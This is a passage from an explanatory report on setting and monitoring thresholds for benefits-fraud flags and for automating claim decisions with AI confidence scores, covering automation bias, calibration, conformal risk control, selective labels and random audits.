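If both values are 2, this gives √6.8, or 2.6, which again corresponds to 90% accuracy. The calculation assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's once we know whether the condition is present. A benefits reviewer has little independent evidence after only rereading the data that produced the score, but much more after phoning the landlord.

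People gain less from decision aids than they could. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the participants' performance with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. The participants performed most like the two least efficient models and fell well short of the ideal.

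*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested 127 people with aids of different reliability and tasks of different difficulty. Their performance always fell short of the best possible, and the shortfall was greatest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. A 2018 thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it.

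### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. There is also evidence that people make too little use of good aids. The two are compatible because the same person can ignore sound advice in one case and follow bad advice in another.

*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people doing an air traffic control task were more accurate than without help when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. Even an ideal decision-maker would show this pattern, so it isn't enough to establish automation bias. In the example where the person and the machine are each right 84% of the time, a person who makes the best use of the machine's advice should be right in 97% of the cases the machine gets right, but in only 57% of those it gets wrong. To show bias, a study has to find that people followed the machine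 more than its accuracy justified.

In a study of computer-aided diagnosis, Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians gave up a correct decision in favour of the program's wrong advice in 6% of cases. To judge whether they trusted the program too much, we also need to know how often it led them to correct a mistake.

The recent experiments suggest that people checking AI or automated advice are more likely to use it too little than too much, but the experiments did not involve fraud examiners. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or be drawn to familiar patterns of fraud. Ugale, who heads the American non-profit Program Integrity Alliance, recommends that agencies' pilots and audits cover how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is. Ugale does not measure how common either bias is.

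Even a little automation bias would be expensive for the invented agency, because most of the claims it flags are sound. If its reviewers judged 19 in 20 flagged claims correctly but refused the twentieth only because it was flagged, they would wrongly refuse about 430 people, at a cost of £1.7 million. That is more than the £1.48 million in improper payments that the reviews prevent.

Telling reviewers how often flags are wrong should discourage them from treating a flag as proof, but it might also encourage them to skim. Botzer and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people were less likely to respond to every alarm once they knew its precision. They also cite a 1996 paper that predicted the opposite, on the grounds that people who expect some false alarms won't conclude that the system is broken. The agency could tell reviewers how serious each kind of error is as well as the precision,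 so that they know why a flag with a 15% chance of being right still deserves a proper check.

### When problems are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images of everyday objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

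Flagging may partly protect reviewers from this effect, because improper claims make up 15% of the invented agency's queue but only 2% of all its claims. If the agency lowered its threshold to 0.01, the improper share of the queue would fall to about 7%, and reviewers might start to overlook problems they would have noticed in a shorter queue. The risk should be greater still in a random audit, where only one file in 50 contains a problem.

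People who search images may miss a rare target because they stop looking too soon or demand stronger evidence before reporting it. A file reviewer who must complete a fixed list of checks is less able to stop early. But after reading dozens of files with no problems, they could still accept a weak explanation for a discrepancy too readily.

### Graded flags

A likelihood alarm has more than two levels, such as red for a probable problem and amber for a possible one. In principle, people can use the extra levels to deal with urgent alarms at once and leave doubtful ones until later. Experimental support for this is mixed.

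Wickens and Colcombe gave each pilot one session with yes-or-no alerts and another with graded alerts, in which an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic" marked the close calls. The graded alerts had no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking was slightly worse with them. In the second, graded visual alerts slowed the pilots' responses when the tracking task was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe cite two earlier studies in which graded alerts helped people with a difficult second task or made their searches more accurate.

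Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice. In *Do we really need more stages?*, the person and machine together distinguished true problems from false ones better with either a four-level alarm or a strict yes-or-no alarm than with a lenient yes-or-no alarm. The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses. A better threshold may therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of extra levels.

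An agency can still use a detailed score to decide which files reviewers read first, without showing them the score. The questions about graded flags concern how people respond when they see it.

### The loan-specialist experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people make better decisions when they see less of an AI's score. They recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real loan applications. Participants earned $0.10 each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refused one that the borrower had not.

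Dreyfuss and Hoong assigned the specialists at random to five conditions. One group had no AI help, and another saw the AI's score as a probability. The other three saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Because both kinds of error were equally bad for the participants, someone using only the AI's score should switch from refusing to approving at 50%.

The group with the 50% threshold was the most accurate, scoring four percentage points higher than the group that saw the full score and six points higher than the group without AI. Its members also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The four-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the full-score group and an ideal decision-maker, leaving the 50% group about six points short.

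Showing people less information can help because they give the AI's score the wrong weight. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a loan cost the same, the loan specialist should approve it, but one who distrusts the AI might not. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't distinguish this applicant from one with a 95% chance, so she is more likely to approve both.

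The gains varied widely between people. Men and women performed about equally without AI, but men improved nearly four times as much with it. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to choose the best threshold for each specialist, and predicted that this would add another 2.5 points on average.

A benefits agency should be careful about copying the design. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they would have done best by always following it, and anything that made them defer to it more would probably have improved their accuracy. Benefits reviewers, by contrast, can gather new evidence by asking for a tenancy agreement or phoning an employer. The agency wants that evidence to change the outcome, and a message that pushes reviewers to agree with the machine could make them less likely to look for it.

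The 50% threshold would also be wrong for the invented agency. Reviewing a claim becomes worthwhile at the agency's threshold of 0.04, but refusing a claim is cheaper than paying it only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be improper. If the agency hides the score, its message should therefore be "check this claim", without suggesting that the claim is probably improper.

### Alarm standards

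Refineries and power stations have tried to prevent the cry-wolf effect by limiting alarms. The main references are EEMUA 191, a British engineering guide; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, an international one. All three treat an alarm as a signal that needs a timely response from the operator. Before engineers create an alarm, they should know how the operator should respond and what will happen if nobody does. An event that needs no response may belong in a log, but it should not set off an alarm.

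The standards also give targets for alarm rates. ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as likely to be acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. An older study, Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, suggests why floods are dangerous. It reports at second hand that when seven alarms came up at once, skilled operators never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one.

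Benefits agencies could adopt the rule about responses almost unchanged. Each flag would come with a reason and a required check, such as comparing the stated rent with the tenancy agreement. If officials couldn't name a check that might change the decision, they would remove the flag. The numerical targets don't transfer so easily, because a claim, unlike an overheating pump, can usually wait for an hour. For claims, the limit should be based on how long each review takes and how much delay claimants can bear.

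### From alarms to case files

The mathematics of combining two judges applies to case files as much as to cockpit alerts, because it doesn't depend on how long a decision takes. The agency must, however, be able to estimate how accurate each judge is and how far their errors overlap. Sorkin and Woods's point that the threshold should suit the pair applies to case files for the same reason.

The size of the behavioural effects is much less certain. Participants in alarm experiments usually had seconds to respond while also doing a second task, whereas a reviewer's job is to check the file. The file also contains evidence about whether the flag is right. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, note that giving operators information to check alarms against has been an effective remedy for cry-wolf problems.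 This suggests that the cry-wolf effect could be weaker in file review, at least if reviewers have time to use the evidence.

On the other hand, a pilot who ignores a true collision alert will soon find out, while a reviewer who passes an improper claim may never learn of the mistake, so reviewers who become careless could stay careless for longer. The alarm experiments can't show which difference matters more. The loan experiment is closer to claims work, but it did not vary how often the flags were false.

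An agency could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to two queues with different precision, for example one with 15% improper claims and the other with 30%. Independent experts would first establish the right answer for every file. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, each queue would need about 300 improper claims, which means about 2,000 files in the first queue and 1,000 in the second. At £40 a file, the reviews would cost about £120,000, not including the experts' pay.

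## Can an AI system's own confidence be used as the score?

An agency can use an AI system's confidence as the score, but only after testing it on cases with known correct answers. Untested confidence is often far too high or too low, and it may hardly differ between right and wrong decisions.

Suppose the invented agency buys a program that reads claimants' payslips and works out their awards. The agency wants to pay awards automatically when the program's confidence is high and have a person check the rest, so a score below the threshold now triggers review.

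### Where confidence comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as employed and self-employed. It calculates a number for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Engineers usually take the largest probability as the classifier's confidence.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Suppose it reads a week's pay as "612" in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98, because the middle digit might be a 7. Multiplying them gives 0.58. Engineers often average the logarithms instead and convert the result back to a probability, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. That gives 0.83, which makes the doubtful digit harder to notice. Token probabilities also reflect how likely the text is more than whether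 it matches the payslip. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) points out that a model that copies garbled text from a bad scan can give every token a high probability.

The agency can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share that agree as the confidence score. Four matching answers out of five give a score of 0.8. Five answers allow at most six possible scores, so the agency has few thresholds to choose from. This method also misses systematic errors. If the model mistakes gross pay for net pay every time, all five answers will match.

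The cheapest method is to have the model write down a number, such as 95 out of 100, next to its answer.

### Calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of decisions that are right, so that, for example, 80% of the decisions scored 0.80 are right. To measure how far a score departs from this, testers group cases by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of decisions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

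Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, report figures that show the calculation. Their image classifier sorted photographs of steel into six kinds of surface defect and got 268 of 270 test images right. (The language model in the title only writes up the results.)

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 0.51 | 86% | 0.35 |
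| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.07 |

The weighted average gap is 0.19. The classifier was right much more often than its confidence implied.

This made its threshold very wasteful. The system sent every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a person, a cut-off that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya picked during development without systematic tuning. People had to review 237 of the 270 images to catch two errors. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both with only 14 reviews, but we know that only in hindsight, and two errors are too few to set a threshold by. The system was right on all 33 images it handled without review, but this is also limited evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them runs from 89% to 100%.

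Calibration error has weaknesses as a test. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which has no data of its own, Lonkar (2026) warns that the result depends on how testers group the cases and can hide poor calibration for one type of document. A calibrated score can also be useless for choosing which awards to check. If a program is right 95% of the time and gives every award a confidence of 0.95, its calibration error is zero, but every award has the same score.

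### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows whether confidence helps an agency choose which cases to automate. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. They put 4,850 questions to it, asking either which of two AI-written answers was better or whether the evidence supported an answer. Their results give these points:

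| JEV decides alone when its confidence is | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| At any level | 100% | 11.5% |
| 0.6 or more | 96% | 9.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 2.2% |

If JEV's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the risk would be about 11.5% in every row. An agency that could tolerate errors in one in ten automated decisions could automate nearly everything, while one that wanted errors in fewer than one in 40 would have to review about half of its decisions. Raising a threshold never increases coverage, but Lonkar notes that it doesn't always lower risk. If a system makes its worst mistakes with high confidence, errors can make up a larger share of the decisions that are still automated.

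### How well do current models know when they are wrong?

Invoices resemble the invented agency's payslips. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC had two small 2026 models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read details such as the total due from invoices and order forms. They scored each confidence measure by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The models' stated confidence and the agreement among five answers both did poorly, with areas between 0.54 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

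Kumar got similar results with GPT-4o, an older model: 0.69 for stated confidence, 0.71 for token probabilities and 0.74 for agreement. The test had only 267 fields, the separate details the model had to find.

Kumar did much better by training another program to combine the model's confidence with other evidence, and so did Jin and colleagues. Both used the legibility of the print. Kumar also had the model read each invoice in two different ways, and compared the values it found and their positions on the page. Jin and colleagues checked whether the value was where similar forms usually have it and whether a different model had read the same value. The areas rose to 0.93 in Kumar's tests and to between 0.91 and nearly 1 in those by Jin and colleagues. Kumar reached 0.90 using only evidence from text-recognition software, without the language model's own probabilities.

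The table shows how many fields Jin and colleagues could automate with each kind of score under two limits on errors. The figures for stated confidence are for whichever model did better.

| Documents | Stated confidence, 5% limit | Combined score, 5% limit | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Combined score, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.3% | 28% | 1.6% | 49% |
| Computer-generated invoices | 1.4% | 68% | 7.0% | 72% |
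| Advertising order forms | 1.5% | 41% | 2.9% | 71% |

These figures depend heavily on how accurate the models were. The models read only 52% to 64% of the fields correctly, so the confidence score had to filter out many errors. A model that was right 95% of the time would meet the 10% limit with every field automated, even if its confidence were random. The combined score was also trained on labelled fields from the same collections, and Jin and colleagues say its layout evidence adds little on an unfamiliar form. A payslip from a new employer would probably benefit less.

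Larger models can do better, at least on other tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities had areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.91. The low figures for small models reading invoices therefore don't prove that stated confidence is always weak.

But strong performance on one task may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues also asked JEV and two GPT models to spot invented content in 200 pieces of general writing, with no reference text to check against. GPT-5.4's stated confidence averaged 0.96, and it agreed with the human labels on 56% of the pieces. JEV's confidence averaged 0.91, its agreement was 53.5%, and the area for its confidence was 0.50. A benefits program may face the same difficulty when it has to judge a claimant's written explanation without a document to compare it with.

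### Confident errors

A confidence threshold misses any error the system makes with confidence above it. On ordinary comparisons between two answers, JEV was wrong in 24 of the 1,155 judgments it made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. On harder questions about specialist knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it was wrong in 9 of 138 such judgments. A threshold of 0.9 would have sent none of these 33 errors to review.

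When the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, JEV made 57 errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 would catch 52 of them, but would also cut the share of these comparisons that JEV could decide alone from 48% to 24%.

A threshold can catch errors made with a confidence of 1 only if it sends every case to review. JEV gave that confidence to 2,332 answers in the main tests, and about 50 of them were wrong according to the benchmarks. Some of those apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks. When a person checked 240 of the evidence questions, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors on them were real.

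Asking a stronger model would hardly have helped with these cases. GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues used in place of a human reviewer, and JEV were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 cases. An official could get evidence that neither model had by phoning the employer, but would see such a case only through a random audit.

### Recalibration

Recalibration converts a system's raw confidence into a probability that matches how often it has been right. The agency compares the system's confidence with its results on cases that have known answers and were not used to train it, then fits a rule for the conversion. It then checks the rule on further cases.

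Isotonic regression is a flexible rule that requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose awards with a confidence near 0.7 are right 80% of the time, those near 0.8 are right 90% of the time, and those near 0.9 are right 86% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the method gives the first group a probability of 0.80 and merges the other two at 0.88. When Kumar applied it to the combined score for invoices, the calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926, because the method creates some ties but otherwise keeps cases in the same order.

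Recalibration would therefore suit the steel classifier, whose scores of 0.80 should have been close to 1. But recalibration can't separate JEV's errors at a confidence of 1 from the correct answers with the same score.

Temperature scaling is a simpler rule that adjusts every score with a single number, called the temperature. For a choice between two answers, it raises the odds implied by the confidence to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their three kinds of question and got very different values:

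| Questions | Temperature | A confidence of 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Harder comparisons | 2.15 | 0.80 |
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 4.45 | 0.66 |

On new questions, the adjusted probabilities were better for the evidence questions but worse for both kinds of comparison. Li and colleagues had fitted the temperatures for the two comparisons on only 64 and 32 pairs of answers. An agency would need more cases than that, and a correction fitted on rent claims may not work for disability claims.

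### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

With a recalibrated score, the agency can set its review band from the costs of errors and reviews. It can also choose a limit on errors and use labelled cases to find a threshold that meets it. Conformal risk control methods do this with a statistical guarantee that holds even if the score is poorly calibrated.

The simplest method limits the share of all claims that the program both automates and gets wrong. Suppose the agency picks 1,000 claims at random and has experts establish the right award for each. At £40 a claim, this costs at least £40,000. For a limit of 2%, it proceeds as follows:

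1. For each possible threshold, count the labelled claims that the program would automate and get wrong.
2. Add one to the count and divide by 1,001.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 2%.

The extra one allows for the worst case, in which the next claim is also an automated error. The rule permits up to 19 errors in the sample. With that limit, the chance that the next claim is automated and wrong is at most 2%, averaged over the samples the agency might have drawn.

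This limit may be too loose for the people whose claims the program decides. If it automated only a tenth of all claims, the 2% could amount to a fifth of its decisions. Jin and colleagues limited errors among the automated cases themselves, with a method called Learn-Then-Test. One version works like this:

1. Choose a limit on the error rate, here 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 5%.
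2. List the possible thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at any results.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the automated claims and the errors among them. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%.
4. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Test the next one in the same way.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

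These are invented results for the 1,000 labelled claims:

| Threshold | Automated | Wrong | Probability of so few errors if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 0.9% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 11 (2.8%) | 1.9% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 24 (4.0%) | 15% | Fail |

The agency should set the threshold at 0.95 and automate about 40% of its claims. At 0.90, the observed error rate of 4% is below the limit, but a program with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about 15% of the time by chance.

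Li and colleagues found that thresholds chosen without this margin for luck often miss their target. They wanted JEV and GPT-6 Astra together to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. The cheapest threshold that met this goal on a labelled sample failed to meet it on the remaining cases in 40% to 50% of trials. They then required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. With 96 labelled pairs, failures fell to about 5% of trials, and to 0.6% when ordinary and harder comparisons had separate thresholds.

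The margin also increases the number of reviews. On two new sets of questions that were difficult for JEV, the pessimistic rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combined accuracy equalled that of GPT-6 Astra alone, but 74% of the questions went to GPT-6 Astra.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labelled claims are like a random sample of the claims the program will decide. An agency can't simply use files its officials have already reviewed, because the review threshold determined which files they saw. The experts' answers must also be right, and the agency must not change the program or its score after choosing the threshold.

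Learn-Then-Test, as set out above, also assumes that cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may not be. If 100 of the agency's labelled claims came from a single employer, the program might read all the payslips correctly or make the same mistake on every one. The agency would then learn little more from those 100 claims than from one.

The error limit applies to all automated claims together, so one group can have a high error rate while the overall rate stays within the limit. Suppose a tenth of the automated claims come from self-employed people, and the decisions on 30% of those claims are wrong, compared with only 2.2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still just under 5%. The agency could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough labelled claims from each.

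Poor photographs could also break the guarantee. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya applied mild blur, noise and brightness changes to their steel images, accuracy fell from 99% to 88%. With stronger distortion, it fell below 40%. The guarantee for a threshold chosen on clear scans doesn't cover dim photographs that claimants send from their phones, and any later change in the mix of claims can also break it.

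### From single fields to whole claims

One wrong field can make an award wrong, so the agency needs a confidence score for the whole claim. Suppose each award depends on six fields, and 5% of the automated readings of each field are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 26% of awards will depend on at least one wrong field. The share would be 5% if the errors always occur in the same claims, and 30% if no claim has more than one.

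Lonkar proposes calibrating the score to reflect the probability that every critical fact in a document is right. The agency would set a maximum rate for each serious kind of error, such as a wrong amount, the wrong person or the wrong pay period, because a good average could hide a high rate of one kind. It could use a threshold only if a cautious upper estimate of each error rate stayed within its maximum and reviewers could handle the cases sent to them.

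Strict limits require many labelled cases. If a sample contains no errors at all, the upper estimate of the error rate, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of cases. To show that errors occur in no more than 1% of cases, the agency would need 299 independent cases without a single error. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995.

Under Lonkar's rule, a system does not qualify to decide cases alone if no threshold meets all the limits, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The hypothetical agency's payslip program would fail because, at its threshold of 0.95, about 60,000 of 100,000 claims would go to a team that can review 5,000. A stricter threshold would send even more claims to review, and the next more lenient one failed the error test.

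Without the program, people would have to decide all 100,000 claims, which is even further beyond the team's capacity. The rule does not solve this problem. The agency could hire more staff, or buy a more accurate program and test it on fresh cases. It could also limit the program to simple claims, such as those from people with one employer and a regular salary, if a new test showed that it met the limits on those claims.

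## How can an agency tell whether its threshold still works?

An agency can tell whether its threshold still works only if it fully checks some of the claims the threshold lets through. Reviews of flagged claims show how many flags were right, but reveal almost nothing about the improper claims the system paid automatically.

### Selective labels

Researchers call the correct answer for a past case its label. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises when doctors give the definitive test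 mainly to patients who already seem ill, so estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong.

Insurers have the problem too. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007) point out in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims* that analysts fit fraud models to audited claims, a small and heavily selected minority, but insurers apply the models to every incoming claim.

Suppose a gang uses stolen identities to make 520 claims to the invented agency next year. The claims look ordinary and all score below 0.04. They replace 520 sound claims, and nothing else changes.

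| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims flagged | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| Sound claims flagged | 8,570 | 8,520 |
| Precision | 15% | 15% |
| Improper claims missed | 520 | 1,040 |
| Miss rate | 26% | 41% |

The agency can fill in the first three rows from its reviews, and those rows show no problem. The last two rows show that its misses have doubled, costing another £520,000. A hit rate calculated from reviewed claims alone would be 100% in both years, because every improper claim that reaches a reviewer has been flagged.

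Retraining the model on reviewed claims wouldn't help, since none of the gang's claims are among them. If the supplier treated unreviewed claims as sound, retraining would make matters worse, because the model would learn from 520 fraudulent claims labelled as honest. The same gap in the data makes comparisons between an old system and its replacement unreliable. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the old system's decisions shaped the data people use to judge the new one.

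Some businesses are missing labels for cases above the threshold rather than below it. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a bank that blocks a suspicious account application never finds out whether it was fraudulent, whereas fraud in the accounts it opens eventually comes to light. A benefits agency that automatically refused high-scoring claims could be missing labels on both sides of the threshold.

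Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim it considers most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim had two characteristics, and in the true model both had a weight of 1. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the insurer kept choosing claims with both characteristics at their maximum, so it could learn the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. Its estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer picked claims at random, with a higher chance for those it thought more suspicious, its estimates settled around the true weights.

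In the simulation, the insurer gets stuck easily because a claim with the maximum of both characteristics is always available. Real suspicious claims vary more, so an insurer that investigates only the top scores should learn something from the differences between them. Revelas and colleagues also have not proved that their random method always finds the right weights. Even so, an insurer that investigates only the top scores would still miss the gang, because the gang's claims never get near the top of the list.

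### Random audits

If the invented agency randomly audits 300 of its roughly 90,000 automatic payments and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of the payments were improper, the chance of finding none in the audit would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of payments audited.

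A 1% limit would still allow nearly 900 improper payments, more than the 520 the agency expects. Even if there were 520, an audit of 300 files would have about an 18% chance of finding none.

For a limit of 0.1%, the previous section's formula gave 2,995 audits without an error. Each error found makes the requirement larger.

| Errors found | Audits needed for a 1% limit | Audits needed for a 0.1% limit |
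|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The agency must choose the number of audits in advance. If it found an error in the first 299 files and then kept adding files until its results met some row of the table, it would have several chances to pass by luck, and its confidence would be less than 95%. For the invented agency, more audits could not show an error rate below 0.1%, because its true error rate among automatic payments is about 0.6%.

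The number of audits matters far more than their share of all claims. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* uses a random sample of about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits measured. If the invented agency audited the same share of its claims, it would check 50 files and could learn very little from them. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* distinguishes these estimates from the department's fraud investigations, which look for individual cases.

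The agency could find more misses per audit by concentrating on claims just below the threshold. About 2% of its claims scoring between 0.01 and 0.04 are improper, compared with about 0.25% of those below 0.01. If it audits the two groups at different rates, it must weight the results, so that an audited claim that had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected counts as 50 claims. It should still audit some of the lowest-scoring claims, which might include the gang's.

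Random checks can also improve a system that otherwise selects cases with high scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which studies how the US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns for audit, reports that even a 10% random sample can cut the bias in population estimates by a factor of more than 2.5.

An agency should audit its refusals as well as its payments. At the threshold of 0.04, the fallible reviewers described earlier would wrongly refuse about 170 honest claimants, and an audit of payments alone would find none of them. Under the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, trained investigators check samples of paid and denied unemployment claims, so they can find both overpayments and improper refusals.

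### How good is the auditor's verdict?

These calculations assume that auditors are always right. If they miss one improper claim in five, a clean audit of 300 files puts the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. If they miss half, the limit is 2%.

Wrong findings against honest claimants distort the result even more, because nearly all the claims are sound. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of improper claims and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. In 300 automatic payments, they would on average catch between one and two improper claims and wrongly flag six sound ones. The agency would estimate an error rate of about 2.5%, more than four times the true rate. A second auditor should therefore check every adverse finding without seeing the first verdict.

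Some errors can't be found by rereading the case file. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates ways of checking claims for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, and assumes that an AI system reading the documents can't detect income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. An auditor who reads only the same documents can't detect it either. For the official SNAP audits, states draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-interview the claimants and collect new information as well as re-examining the files.

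Chohlas-Wood trains a risk model on these random samples, which avoids most of the selective-labels problem. But the public data leave out households that the auditors found ineligible, so the model learns to detect wrong amounts from data that include no claims the state should have refused outright.

Auditors also need a rule for claimants who don't reply. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), DWP assumes fraud when a claimant fails to provide the requested evidence and the claim ends, then checks after four months for new evidence that would justify reclassifying the case. Some of those claimants may have been ill, or may have found a job and stopped opening the letters. Counting everyone who didn't reply as honest would also be wrong, so an agency should publish their number separately.

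### Watching for drift

Drift is a change over time in the claims or in how well the score separates them. The invented agency can track the share of claims flagged, the average score and the precision of the flags every month without opening extra files. With about 8,300 claims a month, chance moves the flagged share by about 0.33 percentage points either side of 10%, so a jump to 12% would be worth investigating.

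These figures can mislead, as the earlier examples of redundancies and disguised fraud showed. The gang's 520 claims would reduce the flagged share only from 10.05% to 10.00%. Only the random audit could reveal them, but a sample of 300 files would be too small, because the expected number of improper claims in it would rise only from 1.7 to 3.5.

With 1,600 audits a year, the agency would expect to find about nine improper claims in a normal year and 18 or 19 if misses had doubled. It could treat 15 or more as a warning. This rule would raise a false alarm about one year in 20 and detect a doubling about four times in five. The audits would cost at least £64,000 a year, while the extra misses cost £520,000. Getting the same reliability every quarter would raise the cost of the audits to £256,000 a year.

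When an audit finds drift, the remedy depends on the cause. If only the proportion of fraudulent cases has changed, the agency can correct the scores for the new base rate. If a new kind of fraud has appeared, the agency needs examples of it to retrain the model, and may also need a separate check in the meantime.

### Can old audits justify today's threshold?

Audit results take time to arrive, and they describe claims that the agency has already paid. Deng's framework for fraud operations, called freshness-constrained audit capacity, treats this delay as part of the risk. It has one threshold for automatic approval and another for automatic blocking. For each period, the procedure is roughly as follows:

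1. Before seeing any audit errors, managers list the candidate thresholds and set an error limit for each automatic action. They also set an allowance for how much the error rate might rise in each period.
2. Staff audit a random share of cases, including some that the system would decide alone. The results arrive after a known delay.
3. For each candidate threshold, the program calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the results that have arrived.
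4. It adds the drift allowance multiplied by the average age of those results.
5. A threshold passes if the total is within the limit. The system uses the most lenient threshold that passes for each action, and people decide everything else.

One of Deng's sample records, for a day of online card payments, shows the calculation. The program had 6,643 audit results, on average 15 days old, and 85 of them (1.3%) were errors. The cautious upper estimate of the error rate was 1.906%, just inside the 2% limit, so the system could approve payments scoring up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of those approved, which together made up 24.4% of the day's payments. The estimate included no allowance for drift. If the managers had allowed for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day over those 15 days, the estimate would have been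 2.06% and this threshold would have failed.

An agency also needs more audits when its evidence is old. If it wants a 1% limit and the allowance for ageing is half of that, the results must show an error rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean audits instead of 299. If the allowance is the whole 1%, no number of audits is enough. The program also needs more audits because it tests many thresholds, and one could pass by luck. In the first period of the card-payment test, with 40 candidates for each action, a 1% limit would have required 784 clean audits even without any drift.

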